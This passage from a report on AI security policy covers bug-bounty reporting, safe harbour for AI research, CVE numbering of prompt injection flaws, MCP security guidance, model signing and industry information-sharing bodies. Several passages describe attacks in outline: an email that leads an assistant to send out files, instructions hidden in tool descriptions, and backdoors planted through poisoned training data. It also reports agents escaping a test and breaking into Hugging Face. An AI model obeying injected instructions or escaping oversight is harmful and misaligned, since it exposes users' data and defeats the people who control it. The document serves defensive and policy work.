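A standard report format would help staff most with reproducing attacks. For the email assistant, a report might give the model and its version, the tools and permissions, the number of attempts and successes, and other products in which the attack worked. Staff could then reject incomplete reports quickly and use software to repeat the attacks in the rest. Companies have adopted only part of this idea. Piao and colleagues note that HackerOne and its competitor Bugcrowd have added OWASP's list of risks for language model applications to the categories researchers can choose from. These shared categories make reports easier to sort but don't help staff repeat an attack.

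A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action or close accounts over good-faith research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges over good-faith security research under the country's main computer crime law. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). For example, someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice may break its terms of use without breaking into a computer.

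On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, make limited exceptions to its terms of service, and support the researcher if someone else brings a claim. This is the most concrete progress on any of the three proposals. But adoption is voluntary, and HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement.

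The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the makers of the email assistant adopt it but rent their model from another developer, that developer has promised the researcher nothing and could still close the researcher's account. To be safe, the researcher would need similar promises from the mail provider and any other company whose system the test touches.

Some developers have their own terms. Anthropic's policy, according to CyberScoop, covers testing done solely to find a reportable vulnerability, and permits only the minimum needed to prove that one exists. That limit is normal for conventional flaws, where one success is proof. But measuring how often a prompt injection works takes many attempts, so policies for AI should explicitly allow repeated attempts on test accounts.

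Companies have made the least progress on notifying every affected developer. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward reports to the supplier of their model or tell researchers which model they use. This would cover companies in the same supply chain, but not competitors whose separately trained models are vulnerable to the same message. A researcher who wanted to warn ten developers would still have to find ten contacts and follow ten sets of rules.

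Each developer added to a shared channel would make a leak more likely, and a leaked prompt injection may be ready to use. To reduce this risk, the channel could first send developers a description of the attack, then release the working text only to those that confirm they have a similar product. The developers would also need to agree on a publication date, or the first company to announce its fix would alert attackers to the same flaw in other companies' products.

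### When an AI flaw gets a CVE number

A CVE identifier is a public number for one known vulnerability, which lets companies, researchers and security software refer to the same flaw. Organisations called numbering authorities assign the numbers. Many are companies that number flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under these rules, an authority may not accept or refuse a flaw solely because it involves AI.

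Under the rules, authorities should also assign a number whether or not a fix exists, so prompt injection flaws can get one even though prompt injection has no cure. But the ability to get past an "inherently imperfect" detection method should not normally count as a vulnerability. A new wording that gets past a filter would therefore usually not get its own number, unless the filter hardly worked or had a specific fault.

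| Finding | Likely outcome under the rules |
|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes an assistant on customers' computers send out files | A number, because the attack breaches confidentiality and customers may need to update |
| The same attack works on an assistant that runs on the developer's servers | The rules allow a number, but the developer may choose not to assign one |
| Loading a model file runs an attacker's code | A number, as for any software that runs hostile code |
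| A user coaxes a model into writing a fraudulent letter | No number, because the user gains no access to anyone's data or system |
| A reworded message gets past an injection filter | Usually no number |

Developers have some freedom in the second case. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers. Under that policy, a flaw like ShadowLeak would probably not get a number, although Microsoft gave one to the very similar EchoLeak. If a flaw is already public and the company declines to number it, the CVE rules require a supervising organisation to decide whether it is a vulnerability. If it is, that organisation must have another authority assign the number.

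OpenAI's approach has some logic, because many organisations use CVE numbers to decide which updates to install, and customers have nothing to install when OpenAI changes its own servers. But without CVE numbers, a customer choosing between two assistants cannot easily look up how many serious flaws each has had.

One attack may need several numbers. Products should get separate numbers unless they share the vulnerable code, so two separately trained models that obey the same malicious email would probably need two. If several applications use the same model, the numbering depends on whether the model can be used securely. An email assistant can arguably do so if its permissions are limited, so each badly designed assistant would get its own number and the model would get none.

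This fits the view of a CVE working group on AI, which told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. Nvidia similarly argues that companies should deal with several kinds of attack at the system level, because the model is behaving as expected. This argument helps in deciding who should fix a flaw, but accepting it can leave model developers with too little responsibility. Google's training made Gemini less likely to follow hidden instructions, so a model's developer can reduce the problem even if an application has to contain it.

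The public record of prompt injection is still small. A database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, links 29 vulnerabilities to the prompt injection category. The latest, from November 2026, concerns a chat assistant that reveals its hidden instructions, a flaw that Microsoft would treat as out of scope. More flaws are certainly known, since authorities can file an injection under another category and many server-side flaws never receive an identifying number.

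AI is also changing how vulnerabilities are published. OpenAI and Anthropic recently received temporary authority to assign CVE identifiers to flaws that their models discover in certain software, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’*. The six-month trial does not cover flaws in AI itself. In *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, the CVE Program requires reproducible evidence and a human check of each finding, and asks for a proposed fix where feasible. Reward programmes could reasonably ask the same of anyone who submits a machine-written report.

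Errors can spread after publication as well. The developers of Open WebUI, an interface for language models, found a page that carried both a notice that a vulnerability record had been withdrawn and an AI-written summary of how to exploit the flaw. A security team that read only the summary could waste hours on a flaw that was never real. GCVE's *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (June 2026) sets out a format for marking which parts of a record AI helped to produce. Readers can use the labels to see where to be careful, but someone still has to correct the mistakes.

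### Whether reward programmes reduce risk

Piao and colleagues cite earlier research that found that reward programmes increase the number of reported vulnerabilities, often at a lower cost than a company's own security work. Google's experience, described in the previous section, suggests that higher rewards attract better reports, but neither finding shows that users suffer fewer attacks.

Repairing a flaw reduces risk only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. Fixing four serious flaws makes an attacker's work much harder if the product has five, but changes very little if it has five hundred. Blocking prompt injections one wording at a time can likewise achieve little, because many other wordings remain. Closing a whole route of attack can make the attacker's work much harder.

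Companies could estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered by comparing two independent searches. Suppose a company's own testers find 40 flaws, outsiders find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The testers found 12 of the outsiders' 30, or 40%. If they found the same share of all flaws, the total is about 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. The two groups together found 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

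This method assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find, and both assumptions are doubtful. Easy flaws tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low, and the error grows if both groups use the same AI tools. Staff also have to decide when two prompt injections count as the same flaw. The estimate is therefore best read as a rough minimum, but it would still be more informative than the amount a company has paid out.

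The end of curl's rewards offers another test of whether paying for reports brings in more useful ones. If the number of confirmed flaws reported each month stayed about the same after January 2026, the rewards had probably not been bringing in many useful reports. The comparison would have to account for AI tools, which improved over the same period and may have raised the number of findings with or without payment.

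To show that their programmes reduce risk, companies would have to publish more than totals of reports and rewards.

| Figure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Valid, distinct flaws by severity, with the number of active researchers | Whether a change in findings comes from the product or from the amount of searching |
| Overlap between outsiders' findings and the company's own | Roughly how many flaws remain |
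| Median time from report to repair | How long users stay exposed |
| Success rate of each serious attack, and of new variants, before and after repair | Whether the repair works |
| Share of repaired flaws that return in later models | Whether the repair lasts |
| Real attacks that used a flaw, and whether anyone had reported it first | Whether the programme finds what attackers use |

The record of real attacks comes closest to measuring risk, but attacks are rare in any one product and companies miss some of them. For AI flaws, the most practical first measure would be how often an attack succeeds before and after the repair. The company can test this with the researcher's own message and publish both rates without revealing the message.

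## Shared standards and shared findings across companies

Competing AI companies' products often have the same weaknesses, as Gray Swan's contests showed. The companies have therefore begun to share technical guidance and reports of attacks and incidents, test one another's models, and adopt common rules. Cooperation has gone furthest where companies have the least to lose. Publishing guidance reveals very little, whereas a competitor that tests a model may learn how to copy it.

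### Technical guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), to which Google gave the data behind its risk map, mainly publishes guidance. Contributors draft its documents in four workstreams on the AI supply chain, the work of defenders, risk governance and the design of agents. A technical steering committee oversees the workstreams, and a governing board of sponsors' representatives directs the project. Companies that sell AI products therefore have a say in the advice on securing them, and no member has to follow that advice. CoSAI reports that OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Alliance have joined the steering committee, which could reduce the number of overlapping lists a company has to consult.

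In September 2025 the Coalition published a paper on signing machine-learning artifacts, which include model files and the records that come with them. To sign a model, the developer computes a fingerprint, called a hash, of every file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Changing even one character in a file changes its hash. A customer who downloads the model recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the developer's public key. The check fails if someone has replaced or altered a file since the developer signed the model.

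A successful check proves that the files have not changed since signing and that the signer had the developer's key, but not that the model is safe. If poisoned training documents have planted a backdoor, the developer will unknowingly sign a compromised model, and the signature will be valid. Similarly, the attackers who sabotaged SolarWinds' build pipeline inserted their code before the company signed its software, so customers received harmful updates with genuine signatures.

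Developers can also sign records of how they made a model, including the earlier model they started from and the data they added. A customer could then trace a fine-tuned model back through each step. But a signed record proves only who signed it and that nobody has changed it since, so a developer can still sign a false description of its training data. The Coalition plans a maturity model for this area, which should help companies decide how much of a model's history to record.

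Signing is of little direct use to developers who build an email assistant on a model they rent over the internet. They never receive the weights, so they have to rely on the company that hosts the model to check the files before loading them.

The Coalition's guidance on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), published in January 2026, is more relevant to them. MCP is a standard for connecting models to tools, which Anthropic released in November 2024. For example, a calendar company can run an MCP server, and the email assistant can connect to it. The server sends the assistant a description of each tool, and the model uses these descriptions to choose a tool.

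A malicious server can also attack through those tool descriptions by putting instructions to the model in them. This works much like the stranger's email, except that the user may never see the text. The server can also show a harmless description when the user approves the tool and change it later. Login tokens, the temporary digital keys that give the assistant access to each service, create a separate risk. If one token opened both the calendar and the mailbox, anyone who took over the calendar server could read the user's mail. The protocol's specification therefore forbids servers from accepting tokens issued for a different service.

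Most of the defences are also used in other software. A company can allow only approved servers, give each one a narrow, short-lived token, and ask for approval again if a description changes. These measures work well against a malicious server, but a legitimate calendar server will still pass on a stranger's invitation, including any instructions hidden in it. In that case, the assistant's permissions have to limit the damage. The Coalition is already preparing a second version of its MCP guidance, so a company that adopts the first will soon have to review its choices.

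### Reports of threats and incidents

Guidance describes known problems in general terms. A company that has been attacked knows details that could protect others, such as the attacker's method and the control that failed. These details are harder to share because they may embarrass the company, expose customers' data or help another attacker.

The leading developers share some of this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that attackers could exploit in advanced models, threats to those models, and new abilities that could endanger the public. The information goes only to other members, which makes it easier to share a working jailbreak, but outsiders cannot tell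 how many warnings members have exchanged or whether any led to a fix. Companies outside the Forum, including most of those that build products on its members' models, have no right to the warnings.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Nvidia announced a much larger group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, on 27 July 2026. Its members include Microsoft, Cisco, Adobe and the Linux Foundation. The Alliance wants to build open-source security tools for AI and to find, fix and disclose vulnerabilities. It also campaigns for open models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, Hugging Face had to use an open Chinese model to repel the attack because safety filters made US commercial models less useful. The Alliance cites needs like this when it argues against restricting defenders' access to open models.

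On 4 August the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and the Linux Foundation published the proposal for comment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Organisations would report security incidents, agent misbehaviour and near misses through a confidential channel. The exchange would analyse the reports, notify affected organisations and look for controls that fail repeatedly. It could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings without naming the company that had the problem.

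The draft requires independent governance, so that no single vendor controls the findings. Independence matters because Nvidia founded the Alliance and sells to many of its members. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes reviews that would cover the whole system, including the model, its tools, the monitoring and the people in charge.

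Reports of near misses may be the most useful. Suppose a fixed rule stops the email assistant from sending private files to an unknown address. Nobody has lost data, so the company has no victim to notify, and the failure may not qualify for a CVE number. The company could still tell others what kind of message misled the model, which tools the assistant tried to use and which rule stopped it, without revealing the customer's name or the contents of the mailbox. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that such cases would have the highest value because companies otherwise never publish them.

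Pooling reports could also speed up discovery. Suppose 20 companies share a flaw and each has an independent 5% chance of noticing it in any month. A company on its own would take 20 months on average to notice it. The chance that at least one of the 20 notices it in a given month is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), so if they shared reports, the average wait would fall to about 1.6 months. The real gain would be smaller, because companies that use similar tools tend to miss the same things. Each company also has an incentive to read the others' reports and keep quiet about its own failures.

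The events of July 2026 suggest that sharing findings can help only if the recipients act. OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to find its own incidents, but AISI's test still had open internet access when its agents began to misbehave four days later. Sharing near misses could have warned Anthropic and AISI roughly two months earlier, when OpenAI first noticed its agents on the internet.

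However, SAFE would not have received that warning unless OpenAI had chosen to send it. SiliconANGLE reports that the Alliance had more than 120 members by early August, but that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined. Their reasons are not public. Without them, the exchange would lack direct reports from three of the companies that know most about failures in advanced models.

### Tests of a competitor's models

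In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and both published their findings that August. Each company ran its own safety tests through the other's API, the interface that customers' software uses to reach a model. Both relaxed some external safeguards so that the tests would measure the models more directly.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly in simulated situations. It looked for flattery of users, help with harmful requests, and attempts by a model to protect itself or undermine human oversight. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on jailbreaks, false statements, deceptive behaviour and conflicts between developer and user instructions.

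| Area | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | The Claude models generally followed the developer's instructions well and resisted revealing them |
| Jailbreaks | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate than the Claude models or o3 |
| False statements | The Claude models refused many more questions, which avoided some errors but made them less useful |
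| Flattery | Most of the models from both companies showed some |

Neither developer's models were better in every area, which makes the results more credible than a comparison in which the company running the tests always wins. OpenAI cautioned against exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models much better and had different access to the other's. The exercise is little help in choosing a model for the email assistant, since neither company concentrated on attacks like the stranger's message. But a competitor's tests can reveal a failure that the developer's own staff have not thought to look for.

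A second round of tests may never have taken place. OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legally binding agreement on further tests in 2026, according to The Information's report *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) explains that each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data. The agreement would not cover unreleased models, so any flaws the testers found would be in models customers were already using.

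Accounts of what happened next differ. Rai described the talks as still under way on 22 September, and Fladgate repeated this in its review of the month. But 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, a Taiwanese summary of the original report, places the discussions earlier in the year and says it was unclear whether the companies had reached an agreement. Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026) says the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but this is weak evidence because Ehsan writes for an investment site and relies on a podcast's summary of the reporting. No results from a second round are public.

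The risk of model extraction could have stopped an agreement, because a tester could train a cheaper copy of a model on the answers it collects. The promise not to keep data addresses this, but it also makes findings harder to prove later, since the tester would have no record of the model's responses. Trade secrets are another obstacle, because the tests may reveal a model's abilities and weaknesses to the company best placed to exploit them.

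Legal liability may be a larger problem. Elon Musk has proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release. He noted that if a company released a model after a competitor's warning, "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan argues that this liability makes voluntary testing unstable, because only companies that take part create written evidence against themselves. The argument is plausible, but the same evidence would give a company a strong reason to fix any flaw it was warned about. A rule that applied to every large developer would keep this benefit and remove the advantage of staying out.

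### A standards authority run by industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to go beyond individual agreements and set up a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to write rules for developers of the most advanced models. As of early December 2026, it is still a plan, as far as is publicly known. One news aggregator claimed it had already launched, but neither the companies nor any original reporting has confirmed this.

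In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

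According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, define how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and set qualifications for auditors. These tasks would fill gaps in current practice. For example, developers currently count attacks in different ways, and a common method would make their figures comparable.

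The planners had not decided whether SAFA should also run tests itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but some planners think it lacks the resources to test them thoroughly. An industry body could afford more staff and computing power, but it would depend on money from the companies whose models it tested, as private auditors depend on the companies they audit.

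The proposed leaders include people with government experience, such as Arati Prabhakar, a science adviser to President Biden, and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, is a possible scientific adviser. The planners had not yet approached some of the people on their list, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, so the list is weak evidence of how independent the body would be.

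The planners modelled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. A government agency supervises FINRA, US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, and a firm that it expels can no longer do that business. SAFA would have none of this legal backing, and a developer that left could carry on selling its models. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the reports do not set out any enforcement powers.

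The companies had wanted federal oversight. 李 reports that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to seek agreement within the industry before the government became involved. Some company representatives still hope for a link to the government later. Without one, SAFA would have to rely on reputation and customer pressure.

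### The Paris declaration

At a meeting hosted by President Macron on 9 November 2026, the governments and companies that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models, clearer responsibilities for developers, and faster sharing of information about serious incidents.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies as signatories, while Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine of each. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new signatories, which could explain the additions but not the omission. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. Stanciuc's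 *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting.

The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could include red-teaming methods and stress-test results. These commitments could make security testing more useful to outsiders, but each developer could decide that an unflattering result was too sensitive to publish.

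The developers also promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Internal use matters because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July, rather than from a product. The promise is hard to check because the declaration sets no maximum time for a shutdown and doesn't require regular tests of the mechanism.

Other passages commit developers to less. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with their existing practices. They acknowledge the danger of abliteration, a technique for removing a model's trained refusals, but do not commit to any particular measure against it. They see value in common incident classifications and faster reports, and will explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. A company could therefore claim to have met the commitment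 on incidents while changing almost nothing about how it reports them.

The declaration's strongest passage requires strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Companies have nothing to comply with in countries where the authorities have not set or recognised any. Stanciuc notes that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks teeth. BetaKit says it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

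### Antitrust and the advantage of large companies

Competition law makes some of this cooperation risky. Competitors may not agree to fix prices or hold back products to weaken competition, and a safety agreement could be used to hide such a deal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow exemption that would let leading developers coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules. Fladgate reports that he warned this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to protect their position from newcomers.

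The antitrust risk depends on what companies share. The Federal Trade Commission and the US Justice Department said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A warning about a malicious email or a flaw in a tool fits that description well, since competitors learn nothing from it about prices or future products. An agreement to delay new models, however, directly limits what customers can buy. SAFE and the Frontier Model Forum's exchange should therefore need much less legal protection than a joint slowdown. SAFA falls between them, since a test that every model must pass before release could also delay a competitor.

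Even lawful standards can favour large companies. Suppose a required test costs $5 million. That is 0.05% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant US developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs safeguards, and Cohere signed the Paris declaration, but he objects to who writes the rules.

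SAFA's planners could reduce this problem by exempting models below a set capability threshold. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be exempt from the first round of evaluations, but might have to take part once their models became capable enough. SAFA would set the threshold, so its founders would decide when a competitor had to take their tests. A board with members from smaller companies, customers and independent research groups would make that power easier to accept.

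Companies have so far tended to join the groups that suit their business. The table uses the Alliance's August membership, the September reports about SAFA, and the November Paris signatory lists.

| Company | Open Secure AI Alliance | Planning SAFA | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
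| Hugging Face | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | No |

None of these six companies takes part in all three. The three companies planning SAFA mainly sell access to models whose weights they keep private, while Nvidia and Hugging Face benefit from the spread of open models. Each side could end up with its own definition of an incident and reporting channel. The Coalition for Secure AI could help, because its members include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, but it writes guidance and does not collect incident reports.

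Companies can also withdraw from voluntary arrangements with few consequences. Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release, although it and most other leading developers had offered such access for about two years. Fladgate reports criticism of the decision but no penalty. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security suspects that many of the new initiatives are attempts to set industry standards before governments legislate. If he is right, the standards could still be good, but companies would have less reason to keep them once the threat of legislation had passed.

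### Adoption of shared standards

MCP shows that competitors can adopt a common standard quickly when it makes their products more useful. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all began to support it in 2025 because a tool built for one assistant could then work with others. This is poor evidence that companies will adopt security standards as quickly, since those usually add work and bring in no customers. MCP's spread also makes shared guidance on its security more valuable, because a common mistake in using the protocol can affect many products.

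Developers have made a modest start on signing models. Nvidia began signing those in its own catalogue in 2025, using a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, another industry group. But a signature protects only customers who check it, and it is much easier for developers to count the models they have signed than the customers who refuse unsigned ones.

Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance have contributed working software. Microsoft contributed PyRIT, its toolkit for automated attacks, and Okta contributed code for managing agent identities. Amazon contributed Cedar, a language for writing access rules, and Palo Alto Networks contributed two tools for protecting agents. Some of this software existed before the Alliance, so the contributions show that members are willing to share tools, not that they have created new protection. The contributions' value will depend on how many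 companies use and maintain them.

No public case appears to show that one of these shared standards or exchanges stopped an attack on an AI system. Confidential warnings may have prevented some attacks, and a failed signature check may have kept a sabotaged model off a company's servers without anyone outside the company hearing of it. The exchanges could publish such cases without naming the companies. A useful account would include when the warning arrived, what the recipient changed, and whether the same attack was later tried and failed.
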